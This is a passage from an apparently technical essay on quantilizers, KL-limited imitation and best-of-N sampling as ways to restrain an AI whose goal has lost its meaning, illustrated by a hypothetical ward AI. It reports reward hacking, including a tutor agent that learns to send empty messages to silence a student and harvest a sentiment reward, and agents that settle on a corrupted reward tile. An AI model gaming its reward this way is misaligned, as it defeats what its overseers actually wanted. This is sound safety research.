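Translating the ward book means deciding what the old words in each entry cover, and each mistake loosens the bound. A designer could instead train a program on recordings of the physician at work to predict his next action from everything that has happened so far, and the AI could sample from these predictions. This learned imitator stores no item called "bleed until the humours balance", so it seems free of the old world model.

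Language models are the most developed imitators of this kind. Before a developer trains one to follow instructions, it only predicts how human text continues, so a sample from it is roughly what a person might have written. Best-of-10 needs no further training, but training a single model to have the same restraint is harder. In a discussion on the research group Forethought's newsletter, a co-author of a proposal for risk-averse AIs called training a quantilizer "an open problem".

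A learned imitator still copies the physician's mistaken habits. On the night of the discovery, it also has to extrapolate because no recording shows what he does once he knows, and an agent searching for high scores may exploit the imitator's guesses.

### An agent can be close to the imitator and far from the physician

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that maximize an imperfect reward while staying close, as measured by KL divergence, to a trusted base policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. When developers of language models use this method, the base policy is itself a model that predicts human text. The agent therefore stays close to a prediction of human behaviour, which may be wrong.

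The formal setting is one long sequence of alternating actions and observations. Trusted humans take the first actions, and the agent takes the rest. The imitator starts with every program that could be generating the humans' actions. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length, then multiplies that weight by the probability the program gave to the humans' actual actions. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

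The KL divergence here covers the whole of the agent's remaining life, in the worst case over what the agent might observe. It measures how much evidence an onlooker would expect to gather that the agent, rather than the imitator, was choosing the actions.

Their Proposition 1 concerns the policies of an agent, an imitator and a human. Suppose the human is a physician who never smothers a patient, but the imitator has seen too little to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The physician's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats, and an agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence from it of zero. But the agent's divergence from the physician is infinite, because the agent sometimes smothers a patient and the physician never does. Cohen and colleagues prove the proposition with the same construction, using a biased coin.

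Training an imitator reduces only the physician's divergence from the imitator. This penalizes the imitator heavily when it gives too little probability to something the physician does, and hardly at all when it gives a little probability to something he doesn't do. A Bayesian imitator can't understate the probability of his actions by much, because its average always includes the correct program. If that program has a weight of one hundredth, the imitator gives every action at least a hundredth of its correct probability. Nothing similar limits how much the imitator can overstate an action's probability. λ measures this overstatement for a translated base distribution, so a learned one has a λ too, and in the smothering example it is infinite.

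### After a simple unprecedented event

Proposition 1 shows only that the gap can exist. Theorem 1 gives a condition under which an agent can use it. An event is any feature of the history that a program could check for, such as "somebody has used a microscope on this ward", and it is unprecedented if it has not happened before. Once an unprecedented event E occurs, then for any target score below the best achievable on U, there is a policy that beats the target and whose KL divergence from the imitator is less than a fixed amount Δ. To get Δ, add up the number of bits it takes to describe each of E, U, and the target score multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, then add a constant for the code that combines them.

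The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any program that might describe the physician.
2. Write a second program that behaves exactly like the first until E happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target score and follows it. The second program is at most Δ bits longer.
3. Each extra bit halves the starting weight, so the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
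4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No recording of the physician can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
5. Every candidate program has a partner of this kind, so the partners together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. After E, they all follow the same high-scoring policy.
6. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

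(The theorem as printed divides Δ by log 2, which in nats gives a looser bound than the proof does.)

The bound is the same whoever the physician was, even a saint. It also doesn't depend on how long the agent acts afterwards, or directly on how much data the imitator has. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened. Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular step in the sequence is itself an event, and a round number such as a trillion has a short description. An agent can also copy the imitator until such an event occurs, which uses none of its allowance.

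The discovery that there are no humours can be an event of this sort, although it is not obviously a simple one. A short program can check whether a microscope image has appeared in the history, but checking whether the evidence now favours a model without humours takes a much longer program, because it has to compare two theories of medicine. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss changes of world model, so applying their theorem to one is an inference. The agent hardly needs the discovery, though, since any simple novelty later that night would work just as well.

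A change of world model matters more for its effect on U. If U has lost its only term and returns the same number for everything, every policy is optimal and the theorem is trivially true. The AI then imitates, and the only risk is the small probability that the imitator itself would start behaving strangely. The theorem applies in full if U can still rank outcomes by another term, such as pain relief after the loss of humoral balance. It also applies if the program keeps computing the old humoral score from the colour of the blood, because the proof works for any computable U.

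### From KL divergence to quantiles

The 1/q limit on a quantilizer's probability ratio keeps its KL divergence from the base distribution to at most ln(1/q) nats.

| Quantile | Largest probability ratio | Largest KL divergence in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 22,026 | 22,026 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 1 in 485 million | 485 million | 20 | 28.9 |

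Step 6 of the proof limits the probability ratio as well as the KL divergence, so the high-scoring policy makes no course of action more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. Taylor's optimality result then implies that a quantilizer that chooses among whole courses of action with q at most 2^−Δ scores at least as well as the policy in the theorem. Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization only as a closely related approach, so this extension is an inference from their proof.

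The theorem gives little cause for alarm at ordinary quantiles. At q = 0.1, Δ would have to be 3.3 bits or less, and the code for a search procedure takes far more than that in any ordinary programming language. If Δ is only 30 bits, the programs that switch at E hold at least about one billionth of the imitator's weight, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises that share to at most one in a hundred million. If the resulting behaviour did a million units of hidden harm, it would add about 0.01 to the expected cost, and ten billion units would add about 93. The k in the bound is now the average hidden cost under the imitator, and a physician's good record is no evidence about behaviour he never showed.

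These figures apply when the agent chooses a whole course of action in a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each decision separately gets a new allowance of 3.3 bits for each one.

Limiting KL divergence is still better than limiting total variation distance, which Cohen and colleagues also considered. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that limit, only the actions that score highest on U become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted human. An action with zero probability under the base policy can therefore become fairly common. A finite limit on KL divergence rules this out, and so does a quantilizer.

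### The tutor that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, a model that predicts text, played the student. A second program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy, so staying close to it meant writing the sort of thing a teacher in a transcript would write. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process.

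The usual method reduces the reward by a fixed penalty on each token's KL divergence. The researchers found this hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to stop it kept the agent from learning anything. They instead capped the total KL divergence for the whole conversation, gradually raising the cap during training from zero to 10 or 20 nats.

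With 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. The agent used most of its nats in the first few messages to make silence the established pattern of the conversation. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, so staying silent used almost no more nats. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or force the student to stay silent, but it used nearly all of them trying to silence the student.

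GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between two and five percentage points, so the ordering is clear, although it depends on the preferences of one fairly weak model.

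A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible, though they did not measure it, that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent while a student went on talking. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as Proposition 1 allows. When they doubled the length of the conversation and kept the budget the same, empty messages were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The behaviour was no more human even though the average divergence per token had fallen.

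The researchers point out that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole argument. In the theorem, the high-scoring policy is simple because "maximize U" can be written as a short program. Silence was simple for a different reason and happened to score well. Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator, and both it and the training method are too weak to show the failure that the theory predicts. The researchers described the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad". The experiment is also limited as a test of quantilizers. Even its smaller budget allows the same KL divergence as a quantile of 1 in 22,026, and it didn't test an agent with 2.3 nats or one with a limit on the probability ratio.

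Still, it suggests that the imitator's weight on simple, unhelpful behaviour can be far larger than the minimum in the theorem. Ten nats are about 14 bits, which is very little code. For a ward AI with a leftover score, some dull pattern, such as writing "no change" in every record, might likewise score well while departing little from the imitator's distribution.

Neural networks can also err in the opposite direction. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to imitate expert movements, such as a simulated robot hand opening a door. The theoretical imitator spreads its probability widely in a situation it has never met, but these networks became more certain the further they got from the demonstrations, until the predicted spread of their actions was close to zero. On the night of the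 discovery, such a network might be sure of an action that no physician would take. An imitator based on a Gaussian process, which compares each new situation with the stored examples, grew more uncertain away from the demonstrations, as it should. The paper addresses unstable training, not safety, and its experiments used continuous movements, so language models may behave differently.

### An imitator that declines to act

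One way to close the gap is to make the imitator deliberately understate probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Where the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the human to choose instead of acting.

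The imitator uses a number α to decide which models count as plausible. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. Suppose three models fit the physician's record equally well but predict different reactions to the discovery. Model A, with weight 0.6, predicts that he will carry on as before. Model B, with weight 0.3, predicts that he will mostly stop bleeding patients. Model C, with weight 0.1, predicts that he will start to experiment. At α = 0.05 the imitator keeps all three, and at α = 0.2 it drops C.

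| Treatment | Hidden cost | Model A | Model B | Model C | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested purge | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.01 |
| Heavy bleeding | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.01 |
| Mild bleeding | 3 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.139 | 0.05 |
| Fresh air | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.30 |
| Rest | 0 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.434 | 0.35 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |

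An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average and gives the purge nearly three times as often as the physician in model A does, at an average hidden cost of about 4.0. The pessimistic imitator acts by itself 72 per cent of the time and asks the physician the other 28 per cent. If model A is true, its average hidden cost is 1.25 from its own choices plus 0.28 × 2.57 from the physician's, or about 1.97. Taking the smaller of the probabilities for informed and uninformed physicians was a version of the same idea, except that the AI rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 instead of asking a physician.

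The guarantee is that a true model with starting weight w stays in the set throughout the imitator's life with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that probability is at least 99 per cent. As long as the true model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the human, a guarantee that Proposition 1 rules out for ordinary imitators.

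The same reasoning should work for a quantilizer, although neither paper draws this conclusion. Because the imitator never overstates an action's probability, λ is 1 and the bound is k/q with the human's own k. If the purge has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives it in 29 per cent of cases when it samples from the weighted average, and in 10 per cent when it samples from the last column. The quantilizer also has to ask less often than the imitator, because it needs a total probability of only q to choose from. With 0.72 available, it can act every time at q = 0.5. At q = 1, which is where it ends up if U ranks nothing, it has to ask in 28 per cent of cases.

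Cohen and colleagues illustrated the imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations no longer match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about three eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. But the travel agent's habits never changed. After a discovery like the one on the ward, models that used to agree would start to disagree, and the imitator would start asking for help again when there may be nobody to answer.

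All of this assumes that one of the models matches the human exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often infeasible, because a computer model of a person never does. The assumption is hardest to meet when the fallback is needed. If the designer's models all come from recordings of humoral medicine, they may all describe physicians who never change their minds. The models would then agree, and the imitator would go on bleeding patients without asking anyone. The designer also has to choose α by estimating w, and the researchers can offer no general guidance on how to do that.

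Their bound on unlikely events is very weak in practice. Under it, an event that is unlikely enough when the human acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts. But with five treatments, a thousand decisions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound is below 1 only if the human would cause the event with probability below about 1 in 10^10,000,000. The limit on each separate action is much more useful.

Nobody has run the full method on a realistic problem. Cohen and colleagues could not test it because keeping weights for every plausible model is intractable, and they knew of no leading language model trained this way. A designer might approximate the set of plausible models with a few separately trained ones, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that those few cover every relevant possibility.

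A similar algorithm appears in a later paper, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025). It starts from several models, some of which may be unsafe. It picks one at random, draws an output from it, and accepts that output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all of them. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after a set number of rounds it abstains. With s = 1 and a single round, the probability of each output is exactly the lowest that any model gives it, so the algorithm is a pessimistic imitator without the Bayesian weights. On the three ward models, it would act 72 per cent of the time. A second round would raise this to 92 per cent, but each treatment would be up to 1.28 times as likely as the lowest probability that any model gives it.

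*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that the protection weakens sharply if an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that tracks rejections and excludes models that look unsafe for the task. The ward has no adversary, but models trained on the same recordings can share a mistake, and then taking the lowest of their probabilities gives no more protection than using any one of them.

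### Sampling from a base model when conditions change

Recent experiments have tested the simpler best-of-N approach in conditions the score was not designed for. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers to each question from a small language model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model stands in for U, while the researchers cared about whether the answer was correct. They also penalised unusual answers. To do this, they trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the size of the error is the penalty.

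The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples for each method, followed by the percentage at 512 samples.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning tasks | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

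On the mixed reasoning tasks, choosing by the reward model alone eventually removed nearly every correct answer. The limit on the probability ratio does not prevent this, because it guards against harms that are rare under the base model, and the base model often gives wrong answers.

Of the three methods, the penalty alone did best on both unfamiliar tests, even though the researchers had trained it only on school mathematics. It ignores the score and picks the most typical answer, so this result gives some support for moving back towards the base distribution when the score stops measuring what it should. On familiar problems the score was still useful, and combining it with the penalty worked best. The penalty also takes far less computation than a set of Bayesian models, but it has no comparable guarantee, because the researchers prove its benefit only in a simplified linear setting.

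In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that can decline to act. A simulated robot arm generated several candidate movements by adding random noise to one planned movement, and a scoring program picked the best of them. The chosen movement was unsafe in 8.6 per cent of cases, usually because the arm pressed too hard. The researchers then trained a predictor of unsafe movements and used a separate set of labelled cases to set a threshold above which the robot would abstain. They aimed for at most 5 per cent of the movements the robot carried out to be unsafe.

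| Conditions | Unsafe movements among those carried out (median) | Share of trials within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 2.7% | 86% |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% |
| Objects left out of calibration | 3.8% | 78% |
| A different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% |
| Noise of 0.25, calibrated up to 0.20 | 8.7% | 34% |

The median unsafe rate stayed within the limit for the three milder changes. It exceeded the limit when the noise went outside the calibrated range, and the unsafe rate rose gradually from 5.4 per cent at a noise level of 0.21 to 11.2 per cent at 0.30. Even in familiar conditions, one trial in seven exceeded the limit. One reason may be that calibration limits unsafe movements as a share of all decisions, including those the robot declined, which is easier to satisfy than a limit on their share of the movements it carried out.

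Singh and colleagues also found that disagreement between the candidate movements was useless as a warning when the variety came from noise they had added. It had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and almost none with safety. When the variety came from the model's own random choices, disagreement was somewhat informative, but much less so than the trained predictor. A designer who wants to approximate the pessimistic imitator with little computation therefore can't just draw several samples from one model and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty. The imitator instead asks for help when different models of the human disagree.

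These tests all use simulated robots, and "unsafe" keeps its meaning in each of them because it mostly depends on measured force. On the ward, the AI could calibrate a similar threshold on deaths. For a limit of 5 per cent, the method needs at least 19 labelled cases for each kind of task, drawn from the conditions in which the AI will act. The AI has no such cases on the night of the discovery.

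## How should the quantile be chosen when the utility estimates may be wrong?

Once its quantile is set, a quantilizer uses only the order in which the utility function U ranks the actions. The ward AI would have prescribed the same treatments at the same rates if its builders had scored the five treatments 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, or had given the untested purge 1,000 points.

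Choosing the quantile takes much more information than ranking the actions. A smaller q brings a higher average score but a looser bound on hidden cost. To judge whether that trade is worthwhile, the designer has to know how much the score rises, how large k is, and how many points of score make up for a point of harm. A change of world model puts all three in doubt. After the AI gives up the theory of humours, it might find that its old ranking still roughly matches how often patients recover, but have no idea what a difference of two points is worth.

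### Weighing the score against the bound

Suppose for now that U and the hidden cost are measured in the same unit. The designer can then count on a net value of at least the quantilizer's average U minus k/q, and the obvious choice is the q that maximizes this guaranteed value. The table gives the guaranteed value for the ward, first with the builders' figure for k and then with the higher figure the AI reached once it understood what bleeding does.

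| Quantile | Average U | Guaranteed value, k = 1.69 | Guaranteed value, k = 2.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 4.04 | 2.35 | 1.47 |
| 0.6 | 5.40 | 2.58 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.68 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 6.80 | 1.17 | −1.77 |
| 0.1 | 8.20 | −8.7 | −17.5 |

With the builders' k, the best choice is q = 0.6, which keeps every treatment except rest. With the corrected k, it is imitation.

The designer can find the best q by working down the ranking and adding treatments as long as the next one's score is above the current guaranteed value. With k = 1.69, keeping only the purge guarantees −159. Adding heavy bleeding raises this to −7.2, mild bleeding to 1.17 and fresh air to 2.58. Rest scores only 2, so the designer leaves it out and stops. The same method gives the best q for any k.

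| k | Best q | Last treatment kept |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 0.01 | Untested purge |
| 0.02 to 0.24 | 0.11 | Heavy bleeding |
| 0.24 to 0.84 | 0.3 | Mild bleeding |
| 0.84 to 2.04 | 0.6 | Fresh air |
| Above 2.04 | 1 | Rest |

The builders should have chosen imitation if the true k is above 2.04, about a fifth higher than their estimate of 1.69. The choice is just as sensitive to the size of the scores. If k is 1.69 but each point of U is worth less than about 83 per cent of what the builders thought, imitation is also the best choice, even though the order of the treatments is the same, and a flat U is the extreme case.

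One inflated score can do more damage. If the builders credit the purge with 1,000 points and leave k at 1.69, q = 0.01 has the highest guaranteed value, 831, and the AI gives the purge to every patient. If they count the extra 990 points as hidden cost, k rises by 0.01 × 990 = 9.9, and every guaranteed value in the first table stays the same. The trade-off therefore handles errors in U only if somebody has included them in k.

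Choosing too small a quantile can lose more guaranteed value than choosing too large a one. Wrongly choosing imitation (q = 1) can lose at most 5.96, because no quantile can raise the average U on the ward by more than that, from 4.04 to 10. Choosing q = 0.1 loses 11.3 when k is 1.69 and 19 when k is 2.57, and the loss grows without limit as k does. This is a good reason to err towards q = 1 when both estimates are doubtful.

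### Quantiles that are too large or too small

One researcher classified the ways a quantile can go wrong by imagining a plot of each action's score against its hidden cost. In the favourable case, most ordinary actions have middling scores and low costs, a smaller group has better scores and low costs, and a very small group has the best scores but high costs. A quantile that is too large includes so many mediocre actions that the average result is mediocre, while one that is too small includes only the high-cost group.

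No choice of quantile helps if the only way to score well is to do harm, because the problem is then in U. The ward comes close to this case if the program keeps using the old humoral score.

The designer cannot tell from U alone which case applies, because the average score never falls as q gets smaller. On the ward, the average score climbs steadily while the guaranteed value rises a little and then collapses, the failure Demski and Garrabrant warned about. A commenter on Jeremy Gillen's essay about setting the quantile, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, expected developers always to be tempted to optimize harder. Each small step towards more optimization does little extra damage, so developers may discover the threshold only after crossing it.

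The researcher who described these cases also suggested a different cut-off, which keeps every action that scores within some percentage of the maximum. This lets in fewer mediocre actions but is more likely to keep only harmful ones. It also depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking. With a margin of 20 per cent, the ward AI would keep the purge and heavy bleeding, as it would at q = 0.11. If the purge scored 1,000 points, the AI would keep only the purge, even with the same ranking.

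To make this cut-off safer, the researcher proposed giving the AI a capped goal, such as building a single paperclip, and leaving suitable tools within reach. The builders could then be fairly confident that at least one safe plan gets close to the cap, and that many similar plans do too. But if the goal has lost its meaning, there is no cap to measure plans against.

### Fixed, capped or sliding

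The simplest rule is for the builders to choose q once, using the old scores and the old k, and never change it. If they chose 0.6, the change in k does little harm, because the guaranteed value is 1.12, compared with 1.47 for imitation. If they chose 0.1, the guaranteed value is −17.5. The rule does at least prevent the AI from lowering its own quantile in response to a new and mistaken estimate.

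Another rule sets q = k/r, where r is the largest expected hidden cost the designer will accept. If r is 5 and k is 1.69, q is about 0.34. This rule ignores the scores, so it can still be used when a value term is lost, but it depends on k. If k is really 2.57, the same quantile allows an expected cost of up to 7.6. If k is higher than r, no quantile meets the limit, and even imitation is too risky.

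Gillen rejects this rule because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. The rule also uses the whole cost allowance even when there is nothing to gain. At q = 0.34 the ward's guaranteed value is about 1.5, compared with 2.58 at q = 0.6. It is better to use a ceiling on cost to set a lower limit on q, and to use another rule to choose whether to go that low.

A designer could also raise q towards 1 as doubt about the score grows. Suppose a point of U is still worth what the builders thought with probability p, and is otherwise worth nothing. The expected gain from a higher score is then multiplied by p, while k stays the same. With k = 1.69, imitation becomes the best choice on the ward once p falls below about 0.83, so fairly mild doubt is enough. If k is also uncertain, the designer can use its highest plausible value.

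This rule relies on the old scores and on k, but more doubt only moves q in the safer direction. Its weak point is p, because someone or something has to notice that the term has failed. If the program still produces humoral scores without raising an error, p may stay at 1. A designer could let the AI raise q on its own but require a person's agreement to lower it, which would limit the damage from a temporary mistake in p.

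According to *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, maximizing expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function. Such an agent could put its doubts into U and maximize the result, without needing a quantile. But the outcome can depend heavily on the agent's starting beliefs, and wrong ones can cause a large loss of true utility. The ward AI's builders may have been unsure how best to balance the humours, but they gave no weight to the possibility that humours don't exist. An AI that has just discovered this mistake has little reason to trust its other starting beliefs about what the builders wanted.

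### Deriving the cut-off from the reliability of the score

Gillen proposes measuring how well the agent's estimates match true value in ordinary situations, and using that to calculate how hard the agent may optimize.

1. Each plan has an unknown true utility between 0 and 1. For each plan, the agent has a probability distribution φ over what that number might be, which it could learn from outcomes that people have labelled.
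2. The designer finds an upper limit B on the average of −log φ(true utility), over plans drawn from γ. This quantity is small when φ puts a lot of probability near the true value.
3. Adding a large enough constant C keeps this quantity from being negative, so it can take the place of the hidden cost in the proof of the k/q bound. If the agent makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, the average of the quantity plus C is at most (B + C)/q.
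4. This inequality rules out some candidates for the true utility function. For each way of choosing plans, the designer finds the worst candidate that remains, then selects the way of choosing whose worst case is best.

Optimizing harder leaves more candidates in play, which makes the worst case worse, so the calculation itself determines q. In a toy example with 40 plans, q was 0.63 when the estimates were poor, and fell to 0.36, 0.1 and 0.02 as they improved. The resulting rule is often exactly a quantilizer, though sometimes it also discards the top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. If the designer instead knows the average distance between the score and the true utility, the best rule is always a quantilizer, as in Taylor's work, and the designer again chooses the q that maximizes the average U minus k/q.

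The simplest way to get B is to check the estimates against held-out labelled cases and add a margin for sampling error. Theoretical limits are also available, but they can be very loose. Gillen cites one that puts the error of a program for recognising handwritten digits at no more than about 16 per cent, when the true error is about 1.8 per cent. On the ward, an overestimate of a fifth is enough to lead to imitation, so a limit nine times too high would always do so.

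The rule needs no guess about acceptable harm, but it relies completely on the labels. Suppose physicians labelled the ward's past cases by how well balanced each patient's humours became. The AI's estimates would match the held-back labels closely, B would be low, and the rule would allow a small quantile. If the AI then discovered that there are no humours, the calculation would not change. Gillen confirmed in the comments that φ stays fixed while the agent is in use.

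The deaths in the ward's records can at least partly replace the labels. If the designer measured the humoral estimates against those deaths, the mismatch would be large and the rule would move towards imitation. The records suit this purpose well because B only has to hold for ordinary practice, which is what they cover, but they leave out every harm other than death. Gillen acknowledges a similar limitation, since people can label only the outcomes they are able to evaluate, and a limit like B tells us little about situations that never occurred in the labelled data.

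Another commenter was not impressed that the rule is optimal, because almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, and it matters whether that worst case is the one the designer should fear. Gillen agreed, and argued that this version has a meaningful limit that designers can determine rather than guess.

### Two early experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al.) tested three settings of the reward threshold δ on an agent in a small grid. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, a corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. After exploring, the agent was supposed to pick at random among the tiles at or above δ and stay there. The table gives the average observed reward followed by the average true reward, over 100 runs of a million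 steps.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary learning agent | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92, 0.01 | 0.84, 0.38 | 0.94, 0.13 | 0.98, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92, 0.03 | 0.93, 0.59 | 0.93, 0.62 | 0.94, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92, 0.01 | 0.92, 0.74 | 0.93, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.77 |

The ordinary agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agents did far better, but their runs varied widely because some also settled on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the differences between thresholds are hard to separate from noise. With one goal tile, a higher threshold raised the observed reward but cut the true reward from 0.38 to 0.05, so a designer who could see only the observed reward would have picked the worst setting.

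That setting, 0.8, was also the recommended one, because Everitt and colleagues had proved a guarantee for δ = 1 − √(share of corrupt states), which is 0.8 when one tile in 25 is corrupt. The proof assumes that good states are plentiful, but most tiles in this grid were nearly worthless. Even so, the threshold should not have mattered, because all three settings admit exactly the same tiles. With one goal tile, an even choice between it and the corrupt tile would give a true reward of 0.45, so the drop to 0.05 probably comes from how the program learned rather than from the rule. The researchers left open how an agent might adjust δ as it goes along.

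Carey varied the quantile in the experiments with the car, the hopping robot and the pinball game, testing 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 with five training runs each. For the car and the robot, the flawed score rose as the quantile fell. The robot clearly improved on imitation only at 0.01. Pinball showed no clear trend.

A small quantile also left these agents with very little to learn from. Carey had 901 recorded games for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. At q = 0.01, that leaves about nine, 38 and four games. Four games are very few for training a neural network to play pinball, which may partly explain why the quantilizers did worse than imitation there.

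### Tuning best-of-N

More recent work on choosing how hard to optimize has mostly used best-of-N, where N corresponds to 1/q. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item. The more answers a program draws, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because of an error in its score. Past a point they call the "hacking threshold", true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this point using samples that have both the imperfect score and the true one.

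The search relies on a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. Suppose the good answers are those the score ranks between the 50th and 70th percentiles, plus the top 1 per cent. The chance of getting a good answer is 21 per cent for N = 1, 26 per cent for N = 2, 12 per cent for N = 10 and 63 per cent for N = 100, so it changes direction twice. It is reasonable to expect only one change when true quality varies more simply with the score, but a designer who relies on this needs evidence that it does. HedgeTune also needs true scores, and an agent whose value term refers to nothing has none.

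Khalaf and colleagues also recommend a softer form of best-of-N, which draws N samples and picks one with a probability that rises with its score, at a rate set by λ. At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, so the agent imitates the base model, and at very high values it always picks the highest-scoring sample. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same idea to robots, after finding that a larger N makes it more likely to select movements whose predicted scores are too high.

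Like best-of-N, the soft version imitates when all the scores tie and never makes an action more than N times as likely as imitation would. But its choice depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so an inflated score for the purge would make the AI choose it nearly every time it appeared among the samples.

The best setting for one score can be a poor one for another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a small set of possible outputs whose true reward averages 0.31 before optimization. Under one imperfect score, the true reward rose to about 0.67 as optimization became stronger, then fell to 0.40. Under another, the true reward fell from the start, so the best policy was to keep the base distribution unchanged. After an AI changes its world model, a score it had tuned as the first kind may behave like the second.

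Estimating k from ordinary cases can also mislead the designer, because harm may be concentrated in rare ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies scores that agree with the true reward on typical outputs but overrate a few unusual ones. The researchers used expert labels on some outputs to correct the score before optimizing. In tests on writing clinical notes and on flattery, the problem remained when the labeled outputs were typical of the model, but was reduced when they were chosen by a method the researchers call envelope sampling.

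If a designer estimated k from 50 past cases on the ward, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of them would include an untested purge. In that event, the designer would put k at about 0.7 instead of 1.69. The best quantile would then appear to be 0.3, with a guaranteed value of about 4.5, when the correct value for that quantile is 1.17.

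## How long can a quantilizer stand in for a suspended goal?

Physicians may argue for months about what health is, and the AI on the ward will have to choose a treatment for every patient every day until someone settles what its goal should have meant. The k/q bound covers only a single choice. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the same agent makes many choices.

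### How the limit compounds

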